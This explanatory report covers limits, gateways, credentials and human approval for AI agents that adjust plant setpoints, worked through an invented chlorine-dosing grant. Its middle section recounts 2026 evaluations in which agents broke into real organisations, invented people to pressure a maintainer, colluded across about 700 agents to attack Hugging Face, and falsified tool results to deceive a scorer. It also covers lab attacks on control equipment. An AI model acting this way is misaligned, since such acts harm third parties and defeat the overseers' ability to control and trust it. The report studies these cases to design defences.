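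The safe-set rule, which requires that fallback control can still bring the process back within its limits after the worst permitted action, is a better test than irreversibility. Taken literally, irreversibility would exclude harmless actions such as heating a furnace by an extra half-degree, because nobody can take back the heat even though the furnace cools again. Small setpoint changes often pass the safe-set rule, but adding a full charge of catalyst or emptying a tank into a river does not, so a permanent ban on those actions makes sense.

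### What human approval can and can't do

Both sets of agencies rely on human approval, and most of these specialists want it too. Human approval requires time, attention and a willingness to say no, and a plant can run short of any of these.

The operator's workload is the easiest to calculate. An agent that proposes a setpoint change every five minutes makes 12 requests an hour. If an operator needs two minutes to check the readings and decide on each request, one agent takes up 24 minutes of every hour, and three agents would need 72 minutes. If the operator can spend only half of each hour on the 36 requests from three agents, there are 50 seconds for each.

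The requests may also come when operators are already overloaded. HSE's investigation of the 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery found that two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the blast, or one every 2.4 seconds. An agent reacting to the same disturbance would have added its own questions. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn of a related danger, that false alarms from AI can distract operators and lead them into further errors.

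People's attention fades even when they have time to check. The 93% approval rate among users of Anthropic's coding agent comes from programmers, not plant operators, but older research on automation suggests a similar problem. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, found that both experts and beginners accept wrong advice from decision aids, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

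People also decide slowly when the decision is expensive. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that an alert can arrive in seconds while the decision to take a production system offline takes an hour. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a laboratory test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which an AI model playing the attacker needed little more than 16 minutes in one run to break in at the network's edge and start acting in the control zone. Nuclear designers in several countries plan for slow decisions by requiring automatic systems to keep a reactor safe for the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action.

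A plant can sort its decisions by how long the process can wait:

| Decision | Time available | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Trip a breaker after an electrical fault | Milliseconds | A protective relay, without an agent or a person |
| Respond to a vessel three minutes from its pressure limit | Minutes | The operator directly, with the safety system as backup |
| Correct a chlorine setpoint | Minutes to an hour | The agent inside its envelope, a person outside it |
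| Switch to a new recipe | Hours | A person, who may start from the agent's proposal |
| Change control logic or an alarm limit | Days | The management-of-change board |

Human approval is an effective safeguard mainly in the last two rows and for the exceptions in the third. Asking operators to approve every small correction would use up the attention they need for larger decisions.

When an agent asks for permission, the operator needs enough information to decide whether to refuse. ETN quotes Lindfors as saying that companies want to know what the AI intends to do, why, and what the risks are. He also wants it to present a plan for undoing the change. A process change without such a plan should go to someone with more time and authority than the operator on shift.

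A plant can also test whether its operators still catch mistakes by mixing a few deliberately wrong proposals into the normal ones, with the gateway set to block any that an operator approves. Even if an operator rejects all 20 wrong proposals in a small test, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, since an operator with that miss rate would catch all 20 about 5% of the time ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Operators should know that these tests take place, which may also help keep them alert.

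### What plants do now

ETN reports that a market survey by Advania, which sells network services, found that AI has only a very small independent role in managing industrial networks in Finland. Lindfors knew of no Finnish plant where AI changes how the network operates without a person's approval. The survey is about network equipment, so it doesn't show how many plants let AI write setpoints.

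Suppliers are preparing to offer more. On 21 October 2026, Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced a joint effort to build agents for industrial operations. Chemical Processing's *Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and HPE Develop Industrial AI Agents* reports that the agents are to "recommend or initiate corrective actions", while staff keep control of critical decisions. Recommending an action is A2 and initiating one is A3 or higher, so a buyer has to settle in the contract which it is getting.

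Many plants may struggle to take back control from an AI agent. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The survey is cited in a report by an industry group, the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) describes. The survey question was not about AI, but it is relevant to the December advice to fall back to non-AI control. A plant can follow that advice for months if its conventional automation still works, but may have only two days if its only fallback is operators turning valves by hand. A plant that depends on manual operation should grant an agent less authority until it has trained more people.

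### Guidance since October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here just means AI. An executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though the three agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

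The three bodies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that one of their examples is manipulating physical actuators in unauthorised ways. Their advice on prevention matches much of what a plant needs anyway, including least privilege and a monitored gateway that allows only listed connections. They also want developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in these controls. After an incident, they say, an agent should resume work only when the organisation's leaders are satisfied with the safeguards.

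The definition of a control incident leaves a gap for plants. An action counts as "instructed" if an attacker prompted it, so an agent that adds too much of a chemical to water because of a malicious maintenance note has not caused a control incident. If a contractor wrote the same wrong note in good faith, the classification is unclear. A plant's own incident procedure should cover both cases, since the operator has to stop the dosing either way. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the monitoring in the practices also leaves out the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts.

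MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response and to write advice on incidents involving autonomous agents. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that such incidents may unfold faster than people can respond. The most recent federal alert, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, covers attackers' agents, not a plant's own. It too recommends least privilege, which would also limit what an intruder could do after taking over a plant's agent.

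## Agents that exceeded their assigned scope in 2026

The October advice to assume that agents will exploit weaknesses in their controls followed a summer in which several agents had done so. These cases bear on how a plant sets limits when it grants an agent permissions. It can put a limit in the agent's instructions, such as "never set chlorine above 1.0 mg/l", or have a gateway or controller refuse anything higher. An instructed limit works only if the agent follows it, while an enforced limit works even if the agent tries to exceed it, as long as nothing bypasses the control. Some limits are neither instructed nor enforced, because people assumed that an agent would respect them and never wrote them down.

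Three organisations have described agents that went beyond their task in security tests. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, found a similar problem that month and describes it in its *Incident Report*. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on 26 August. Both cover agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In all three cases, the testers had asked a model to break into a computer set up for the purpose, typically to find a hidden piece of data called a flag.

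| | Anthropic | AISI | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the testers authorised | Breaking into a fictional target to find the flag | Solving a challenge on a simulated network, with internet access for downloading tools | Finding the flag through one specified weakness, without help from other agents |
| Limit that existed only in writing or in people's minds | A statement that there was no internet access, which was false | An expectation that agents wouldn't act against real people | A rule against using any other method |
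| Limit that something enforced | None that kept agents off the internet | Separation from AISI's own systems, which held | Isolation from the internet and from other agents, which failed |
| Who noticed | Anthropic, when it reviewed old runs | AISI's security team, through general monitoring | OpenAI's staff, who saw several signs before they understood them |
| How long it took | About three months for the earliest case | Three days | Nine days from the start of the intrusion |

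### A description mistaken for a limit

Anthropic told the agents in its prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open. The prompt did not limit where the agents could look for the flag, so its statement about internet access was only an incorrect description of the environment. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six in which an agent had broken into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and the two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the break-ins.

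The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a real company's systems, including a database with several hundred rows of production data. In every run, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this did not make it stop. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a harmful software package would be a real attack if the internet was real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation and published the package. The package ran on 15 systems in about an hour before the public registry's security software removed it. A newer research model broke into one company and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

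Anthropic is somewhat encouraged by the newest model's behaviour but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. It thinks the agents would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. This is the best argument for clear instructions in any of these cases, but Anthropic made the judgement after the event and nobody has published a test of it.

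A plant could make the same mistake while commissioning an agent. Suppose engineers tell a dosing agent that its setpoint tool writes to a simulator, but someone connects the tool to the live controller for a quick check and forgets to disconnect it. The agent may then try large changes that would be sensible in a simulator, and treat a customer's complaint as part of the test. The test system should have no connection to live equipment, and the live controller should keep its own limits throughout the trial, because rewording the prompt would not make the setup safe.

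### An expectation nobody wrote down

AISI opened the internet connection on purpose and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block misuse. It didn't tell the agents to leave real people alone. Before this incident, it hadn't been clear to AISI that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 17 came from Mythos 5, in what must have been nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and staff contained the activity within about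 an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm.

AISI had given the test agent no instruction about inventing colleagues, so the case can't show whether one would have worked. Few people would have thought to forbid this, which shows how hard it is to write a complete list of prohibitions. If a grant instead lists what an agent may do, and a gateway blocks everything else, no one has to predict such behaviour in advance.

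A faulty prompt led some of the AISI agents to conclude that no solution existed within their scope. AISI sees good reason to think that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although other agents broke them even when they had the information they needed. OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. None of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed while planning together.

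Operators can unknowingly set an agent an impossible task, such as holding chlorine at 0.8 mg/l when a dosing pump has lost half its capacity. If the instructions treat anything below 0.8 as failure, the agent has a reason to look for other tools, as models did in the tool-choice experiments after a few error messages. The grant should therefore state that "I can't reach the target" is an acceptable result and name the person who receives that report.

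### A written rule and a barrier that leaked

OpenAI's test had both a written rule and real barriers. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that, under the instructions, agents could use only the intended method and any other would count as failure.

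About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could deceive it. According to METR, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and one wrote that it was "potentially outside intended scope".

The warning also led many agents to look for ways to falsify their records, because they believed the scorer would read them to see how they had obtained the flag. METR found false tool results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, although all the examples it saw were small trials. The scorer never checked the method, and OpenAI's rule was not enforced. The attempts at falsification are another reason to keep an agent's log where the agent cannot access it.

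METR's account also has limits. Its investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including instances of a model that had taken part in the attack. They caught some of the agents' errors and expect they missed others. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where it says so.

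The technical barriers also failed. OpenAI had given its agents an internal store of software packages so that they could install what they needed without going online. The agents used the store to communicate with each other and to reach the internet. A weakness in any service that a limit lets agents reach can therefore defeat the limit, and a plant's enforcement gateway is one of those services. This is a reason to keep the gateway simple, for example by having it only compare a tag, a value and a plant state with a grant, and to keep a second limit in the controller or safety system that still works if the gateway fails.

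### Signs that people saw and let pass

According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that the run did not need to stop. By 5 July the agents' traffic had brought down the software store, so OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

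The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. The people leading the response in early July hadn't realized that the agents were communicating, even though colleagues had seen it six weeks earlier.

Night-shift staff at a waterworks could easily make the same decision as the staff on call on 27 June and let the agent keep running, because it is doing useful work, its odd behaviour has hurt nobody yet, and stopping it means more work. A rule set in advance would spare them that decision. For example, the gateway could suspend a grant after three requests outside its scope in one hour, switch to fallback control, and restore the grant only after a person has found the cause.

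Such a rule is possible only when a system, such as a gateway, enforces the scope. A gateway that refuses a request records the refusal immediately. An agent that ignores a scope limit in its prompt issues an ordinary command from an authorised account, and someone has to search for it. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 runs to find six such cases.

### How much an instruction is worth

Instructions do influence agents. In Santos-Grueiro's experiments, the larger models almost always stopped when they received a notice that their approval had ended. But an agent in a plant makes the same decision many times. Suppose it chooses a setpoint every five minutes and respects a written limit in 99.9% of its decisions. At 288 decisions a day, it will break the limit every three and a half days on average. An instruction followed at that rate can reduce refusals at the gateway, but it is far too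 weak to protect the public on its own from a dosing pump set outside its limit.

That average also assumes that breaches are independent, and those at OpenAI were far from independent. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack on Hugging Face began, and more than 90% quickly joined in. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent had paused after reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and another agent then wrote "GO" and gave it six minutes.

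Ten agents running on one model in one plant are closer to a single risk than to ten small ones, particularly if they can write to each other. They may not need a messaging tool to do so, since a shared maintenance log where every agent can leave notes would be enough. Only a grant recorded at the gateway should count as permission, however urgent another agent's message sounds.

Better training may make breaches rarer, but it had not eliminated them by autumn 2026. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is a second-hand account of unpublished tests, so it is weaker evidence than the incident reports.

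### One gateway with fourteen open sessions

The closest evidence from industrial equipment is a Booz Allen laboratory test in which an AI model, in one run, reached the control zone in just over 16 minutes. The testbed imitated a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm, but was not connected to a working plant. Help Net Security reports that the models met all eight of Booz Allen's objectives, including moving the arm. The rules required a person's approval before any physical action.

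A single supervisory gateway, the computer through which operators' software reaches the equipment, already had open, authenticated sessions with 14 devices, including every programmable controller the model had identified. Anyone who controlled the gateway could send commands to all 14 without logging in to any of them. This design is normal for a supervisory system, because operators need to see the whole plant at once and can't wait for a login. But a limit on which devices an agent may use has no effect if the agent can act through the gateway's sessions.

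OpenAI's software store had a similar weakness. Many runs used the same credential for it, and agents could build their first message board with that credential alone. In both cases, the shared access stayed open even when no one had a task that needed it.

An agent's enforcement gateway should therefore have its own sessions rather than inherit the supervisory system's. For chlorine dosing, it needs a connection to one controller and a credential that works only on that controller. The gateway can keep the connection closed except when it has a command to send. If each of the 288 daily writes takes 20 seconds, including login to a slow controller, the connection is open for 96 minutes a day instead of 24 hours. Cutting the number of devices the gateway can reach from 14 to one matters more, because an intruder in the gateway could wait up to five minutes for the next session.

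Some protections in the test worked for a while. Firewalls and monitoring software slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller at first rejected a stop command. In one run, a setting at the equipment prevented a remote command from starting a motor. Like a controller's physical key, such a setting can restrict everyone on the network, including an agent with a valid login. But when one route was blocked, the models often found another, and a single blocked start doesn't show how reliable these settings are. A plant that depends on such a setting should also check whether software can change it remotely.

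### When the controller accepts a command and little happens

An agent that can reach a controller cannot necessarily change the process that the controller runs. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this difference by connecting four commercial controllers to simulated processes and instructing agents to cause a lasting harmful condition. It scored what happened in the process separately from what the controller accepted.

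In 137 of 240 attempts, a controller accepted a write to a value that the running process used. In 75 of these, the physical condition lasted long enough to count. In the other 62, the agent wrote to the right part of the control system but did not achieve a lasting effect. Zhou and colleagues point out that control logic may overwrite a value, or that the change may not be enough to sustain a physical condition.

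An honest agent may also report success while the chlorine level keeps falling if it treats "write accepted" as "chlorine corrected". The log needs the later process readings as well as the value read back, and the agent's task should end only when the process has responded. Investigators should still count a write to a tag outside the agent's grant as exceeding its scope, even if the control logic reversed the change a second later, because the same write might take effect when the plant is in another mode.

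### Why none of this gives a rate for plants

In all three incidents, the agents' assigned task was to break into something, not to run a company's plant. Breaking into a second system was therefore a much smaller departure from their task than it would be for an agent that adjusts a dosing pump. The testers had also switched off safeguards that normally accompany these models. Anthropic believes its usual safeguards would have blocked what its agents did, and METR thinks OpenAI's would likely have blocked many of the actions in the attack. The Booz Allen and PLCBench agents stayed within their instructions, because the researchers had asked them to attack the equipment.

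The frequencies can't be applied directly to an industrial plant either. Anthropic found about one such run in 23,500, whereas AISI found one in 12. Differences in the task, the model and the openness of the network could explain much of the gap, and a plant would differ from both cases in all three. Explanations of the agents' behavior rely largely on their written reasoning, which doesn't prove why they acted as they did.

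There is no publicly documented case of an industrial agent exceeding the permissions a plant had granted it. However, attackers have begun to use AI against infrastructure. In May the industrial security company Dragos reported an intrusion into several Mexican government organisations in which commercial AI identified a water-sector management interface as a route towards the control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached them. According to Help Net Security, attackers have disrupted water utilities in at least seven US states and stopped a British gas-turbine plant for four days, but nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

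The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that authorised agents keep to their limits, because few plants appear to let a language-model agent write to equipment yet, and a shared login could hide an agent's breach. Tests that give an agent an ordinary job and limited permissions could provide better evidence. Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other operational technology, may be a suitable place to run them. The US Energy Department's cyber-security office (CESER) and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed the testbed, which CESER (2026) announced in July.

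## One grant written out for a water-dosing agent

The waterworks, the agent and the grant in this example are invented. The works takes in river water and normally sends out 300 cubic metres an hour. The water passes through filters and ultraviolet light, receives chlorine, and then enters a 500 cubic metre contact tank, where the chlorine has time to kill bacteria and viruses. A controller feeds the chlorine in proportion to the flow and slowly adjusts the dose until an analyser at the tank's outlet reads the setpoint. The agent chooses that setpoint, which needs to change with the river's temperature because chlorine works more slowly in cold water.

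| Term | Grant 118 |
|---|---|
| Agent | dosing-agent-3, model build 14 |
| Issued by | Shift supervisor 4 |
| Purpose | Disinfect the water fully, using no more chlorine than that takes |
| May write | One tag, the outlet chlorine setpoint |
| Range | 0.80 to 1.20 mg/l |
| Largest step | 0.02 mg/l |
| Frequency | At most one write a minute |
| Operator's consent | Needed for each step to a value below 1.00 mg/l; lapses after 10 minutes |
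| Plant state | Normal operation only: flow of 200 to 400 m³ an hour, pH below 8, ultraviolet lamps on, analyser free of faults and calibrated within five days |
| Valid | 08:00 to 12:00 today |
| Credentials | 15 minutes each, none lasting past 12:00 |
| Forbidden | Changing alarm limits, pumps, flow, control logic or the safety system; passing the grant to another agent; renewing it |
| Log | The gateway's log, copied out through a data diode |
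| Fallback | Conventional control at 1.00 mg/l |

The consent rule covers only low values because too little chlorine is the more urgent danger. The agent also asks fewer questions this way, since it can raise the setpoint from 1.00 without asking.

The supervisor can pass on only authority that she holds. US rules reproduced by EPA (2015), the federal environmental regulator, require each state to keep a register of qualified operators and allow only those operators to run a public supply. The same rules let a supplier exceed the normal chlorine ceiling for as long as it takes to deal with a threat to public health. The grant does not let the agent make that decision. If the river is contaminated, a qualified operator enters the higher value directly, and the gateway still rejects any value above 1.20 from the agent.

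### Checking the range against drinking-water rules

In the United States, disinfectant in water entering the pipes may not stay below 0.2 mg/l for more than four hours, according to *§ 141.72 Disinfection* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. The maximum for chlorine is 4.0 mg/l, according to FindLaw's *Maximum residual disinfectant levels*. The grant covers only levels between these two limits.

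Neither figure would work as the gateway's own limit. According to the State of Oregon, suppliers meet the ceiling as a running annual average of monthly averages, so a works that averaged 10 mg/l for one month and 1 mg/l for the other eleven would comply, with an annual average of 1.75 mg/l. The floor allows a shortfall to last four hours, which is the full duration of this grant.

Chlorine limits and typical levels differ widely in other countries. The World Health Organization's *Chemical fact sheets* give a guideline value of 5 mg/l, which WHO considers conservative, and most disinfected water contains 0.2 to 1 mg/l. NI Water (2026) states that Northern Ireland's regulations set no limit for chlorine, though the company has agreed an upper limit of 5 mg/l with health officials and the regulator. In England and Wales, most companies aim to stay below 1 mg/l, according to the Drinking Water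 Inspectorate's consumer page *Chlorine*. Bristol Water typically adds between 0.5 and 1.0 mg/l. Water in the upper half of the grant's range would therefore be safe to drink in Britain, but its chlorine level would be high by local standards, and people living near the works might complain about the taste.

A German waterworks would have to rewrite the grant. *Informationen über Aufbereitungsstoffe und Desinfektionsverfahren* (2025), a notice on treatment chemicals from the utility WVV, lists a maximum of 0.3 mg/l of free chlorine after treatment. Every setpoint in the grant is more than twice that.

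The upper limit is needed to control by-products as well as taste. Chlorine forms by-products when it reacts with organic matter in river water, and the eCFR gives annual-average limits for two groups of them, 0.080 mg/l for trihalomethanes and 0.060 mg/l for haloacetic acids. An agent that stayed at 1.20 all summer might push a works over those limits even if none of its writes were refused.

The lower end of the range is harder to judge, because disinfection depends on time as well as concentration. Engineers multiply the chlorine left at the tank's outlet, $C$, by the contact time in minutes, $t$. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guide to the selection of chemical disinfection systems*, written for private supplies, cites WHO's advice of at least 0.5 mg/l after 30 minutes, which makes $Ct = 15$. Regulations in England and Wales prescribe no value. Some water takes a short cut through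 any tank, so the guide counts only 30% of the average time as contact time unless the owner has a better estimate. For this tank at normal flow,

$$t = 0.3 \times \frac{500}{300} \times 60 = 30 \text{ minutes}$$

and a setpoint of 0.80 gives a $Ct$ of 24. At 400 cubic metres an hour the contact time drops to 22.5 minutes and the $Ct$ to 18. At 480 it would be exactly 15. That is why the grant defines normal operation by a flow of at most 400. A range of 0.80 to 1.20 with no flow limit beside it would tell a reviewer very little about whether the water is safe.

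Even a $Ct$ of 30 is far too low for some parasites. At 10 °C, pH 7.5 and 1.0 mg/l, the tables in eCFR's *§ 141.74 Analytical and monitoring requirements* require a $Ct$ of 134 to inactivate 99.9% of *Giardia* cysts. No setpoint in the grant produces a $Ct$ near that in this tank, so the works relies on its filters and lamps to control *Giardia*. The agent loses its authority if the lamps go out.

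### Fifteen-minute or five-minute credentials

Suppose the supervisor revokes the grant, but a network fault keeps the news from the gateway. The exposure bound gives the most that the agent could still do. With a fresh 15-minute credential, a gateway clock that is 30 seconds slow and a minute between writes,

$$N = \left\lfloor \frac{900 + 30}{60} \right\rfloor + 1 = 16$$

and 16 steps of 0.02 add up to 0.32 mg/l. A five-minute credential allows $\lfloor 330/60 \rfloor + 1 = 6$ writes and 0.12 mg/l.

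| | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writes after revocation, at most | 16 | 6 |
| Movement the credential allows | 0.32 mg/l | 0.12 mg/l |
| Highest setpoint, starting from 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Highest setpoint, starting from 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Renewals in four hours | 21 | 63 |
| Time left for a renewal to succeed | 3 min 45 s | 1 min 15 s |

With the longer credential, a setpoint that starts at 1.00 reaches the range limit of 1.20 after ten writes, and the gateway refuses the rest. If it starts at 0.80, the range allows 0.40 of movement, so the credential runs out before the setpoint reaches the limit.

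The last two rows apply if the agent's computer requests a new credential after 75% of the old one's life, as OPC UA clients do with their keys. A five-minute credential needs three times as many renewals as a 15-minute one. The extra load on the server is trivial, but the agent depends more heavily on the network between the gateway and the server that issues credentials. If that network fails for two minutes at a random moment, a 15-minute credential always survives, while a five-minute one runs out about one time in five. A ten-minute failure would stop the agent slightly more than half the time with the longer credential and every time with the shorter one. Each stop switches the loop to fallback control and adds to the operator's work, probably while the network fault is causing other problems.

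In return, starting from 1.00, the works would cap the worst case at 1.12 instead of 1.20. That difference wouldn't affect anyone's health, so 15 minutes is the better choice here. A wider range or larger steps could change that.

The setpoint trend shows a runaway agent's changes at once, but the operator can't rely on the chlorine reading to show them. Sixteen writes take 15 minutes and the contact time is 30 minutes, so most of the water dosed at the new rate won't have reached the analyser when the credential expires.

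### Four requests at the gateway

Four requests arrive on four different mornings, each under a fresh grant on the same terms. The setpoint is 1.00 when each of the first three arrives and 1.04 when the fourth arrives.

| Request | Decision | Log entry | Operator's screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14, raise to 1.02 as the river cools | Allowed | All limits met; wrote 1.02; read back 1.02 | A mark on the setpoint trend; agent in control, 2 h 45 min left |
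| 10:02, raise to 1.02 while the analyser is stuck | Refused, grant suspended | Value in range; analyser unchanged for 12 min; feedback off, dosing by flow only | Alarm: analyser stuck, test the water by hand |
| 10:41, lower to 0.98 with the operator's consent, after the flow has doubled | Refused, grant suspended | Consent given 10:33, still live; flow 600, limit 400; setpoint left at 1.00 | Alarm: flow out of range, $Ct$ now 15.0; consent cancelled |
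| 12:01, raise to 1.06 | Refused | Grant expired 12:00; renewal prompt of 11:30 unanswered; controller returning to 1.00 | Fallback in control; agent's last value 1.04; supervisor has not replied |

The log entries are shortened here.

The first request needs no attention from anyone. The read-back proves that the controller accepted 1.02, but the operator couldn't confirm the change in the water with a hand-held photometer, because a single step is smaller than the photometer's error, which is about 0.05 mg/l according to the Drinking Water Inspectorate's guide.

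On the second morning the analyser is stuck at 0.91. The agent responds with 1.02, which is reasonable if the reading is true and well inside the range, so a gateway that checked only numbers would let it through. This gateway refuses because the reading hasn't moved for 12 minutes. Refusing the write isn't enough, because conventional control at 1.00 uses the same analyser and would keep adding chlorine to correct a permanent shortfall of 0.09. The controller has to ignore the analyser and feed a fixed amount per cubic metre, based on the ratio from before the fault. *Chlorination as an example of a critical control point*, from Australia's health research council (NHMRC), describes the ideal dosing system as flow-proportional with feedback. A works that has both can lose the feedback and still dose sensibly.

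The operator then has to test the water by hand. US rules let a works replace a failed monitor with hand samples every four hours, for up to five working days. At normal flow, 1,200 cubic metres would leave the works between samples, so the operator should take the first sample immediately and a second within the hour.

On the third morning, at 10:31, the agent asks to lower the setpoint to 0.98 because the river has warmed, and the operator agrees at 10:33. The decision is sound because the contact time is 30 minutes, which would give a $Ct$ of 29.4. At 10:38 a neighbouring works fails and this one doubles its output to make up the loss, which cuts the contact time to 15 minutes. When the agent sends its command at 10:41, the operator's consent is genuine, recent and for exactly this change, but a setpoint of 0.98 would now give a $Ct$ of only 14.7. The gateway refuses the command because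 it checks the current flow when it writes a setpoint.

The fallback setpoint leaves no margin, since 1.00 mg/l for 15 minutes gives a $Ct$ of exactly 15. An operator can raise the setpoint to 1.20, for a $Ct$ of 18, but that helps only water that hasn't yet been dosed. Water already in the tank is moving through twice as fast as planned, and only a lower flow gives it more time. NHMRC warns that rapid changes in flow compromise chlorination. The agent has no permission to change the flow and shouldn't have it, because a person must weigh weaker disinfection against the town running short of water.

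On the fourth morning the supervisor is out at the river intake and doesn't answer the renewal prompt. The agent's authority therefore ends at noon, even though the agent has done nothing wrong and the plant is running normally. Its last credential, issued at 11:49, lasts 11 minutes instead of 15 because no credential may outlive the grant. The controller then moves the setpoint from 1.04 back to 1.00 in two small steps. It returns to 1.00 rather than holding 1.04 until someone reviews it because a single fallback value is easier for everyone on shift to remember, and 1.00 gives a $Ct$ of at least 22.5 at any normal flow.

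Dosing is a little less precise until the supervisor returns. If this happened every week, the waterworks should name a deputy who may also issue the grant. The Wisconsin Administrative Code similarly requires owners of treatment plants that run unattended to designate standby operators and provide a manual override for every function.

### A wrong reading that keeps every write in range

The stuck analyser was easy to catch. Suppose instead that the analyser reads 0.45 mg/l too high, but its readings rise and fall with the dose, it reports no fault and it passed its calibration two days ago. NHMRC notes that some contaminants and other oxidants can make chlorine readings too high, whatever the measurement method.

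The controller holds the reading at 1.00, so the water really contains 0.55. On a warm afternoon the agent asks to lower the setpoint by 0.02, and it later makes the same request twice more. Each time, the operator looks at the screen, sees the chlorine reading exactly on target and consents. The setpoint is now 0.94 and the true value is 0.49, which at normal flow gives a $Ct$ of 14.7, just below WHO's figure. Seven more steps would lower the setpoint to 0.80 and the true value to 0.35, for a $Ct$ of 10.5.

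Every write is in range, the operator has approved each one, and the log contains no refusals. The operator's approval adds no protection here because it is based on the same analyser readings as the agent's request. Replacing the agent with an experienced operator wouldn't help much either.

A second chlorine analyser, belonging to the safety system, must catch this. It needs its own sample pipe and a different measuring method, and it should be wired to an alarm and a shut-off that neither the agent nor the gateway can change. An alarm set at 0.60 mg/l sounds at the true value of 0.55, before the agent has requested anything. A shut-off set at 0.50 stops the supply when water from the third step reaches the outlet.

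Under US rules, works that don't filter their water can choose a shut-off of this kind, but the 0.2 mg/l threshold would be too low to trigger it in this case. The alternative is backup dosing equipment, which suppliers must use if the state decides that a sudden shut-off would endanger health or interfere with firefighting. The invented works can use a shut-off because it has a reservoir of treated water to draw on. A works without a reservoir might have to rely on the alarm, a second dosing line and an operator who can arrive quickly.

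An interfering substance might make both analysers misread, but the chlorine feed gives a cruder check that doesn't depend on measuring chlorine in the water. If the river water normally uses up 0.6 mg/l, a true 0.94 mg/l at the outlet would take 1.54 grams of chlorine per cubic metre, or 462 grams an hour. With only 0.49 mg/l at the outlet, the pumps would be feeding 327 grams an hour, about 29% less. Wisconsin's list of alarms for unattended plants includes chemical feed outside its desired range. A cleaner river would also lower the feed, so the alarm can't identify the cause, but it gives somebody a reason to take a sample.

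A hand test would settle the matter in most cases, since an error of 0.45 is nine times the photometer's. US rules require a works to calibrate a continuous analyser against a hand sample at least every five days, unless the state approves another method. In five days a supervisor could issue 30 four-hour grants in good faith. Bristol Water's staff check chlorine levels daily, which would cut the number to six. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Guidance on Calibration and Analytical Quality Control for Residual Chlorine Measurements* (2020) reminds companies that they must test at service reservoirs and customers' taps as well as at the works. A shortfall would show up there too, but only after the water had left the works. The renewal screen should therefore display the latest hand test and its age next to the analyser's reading, and the supervisor should ask for a new test before renewing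 if the two disagree.
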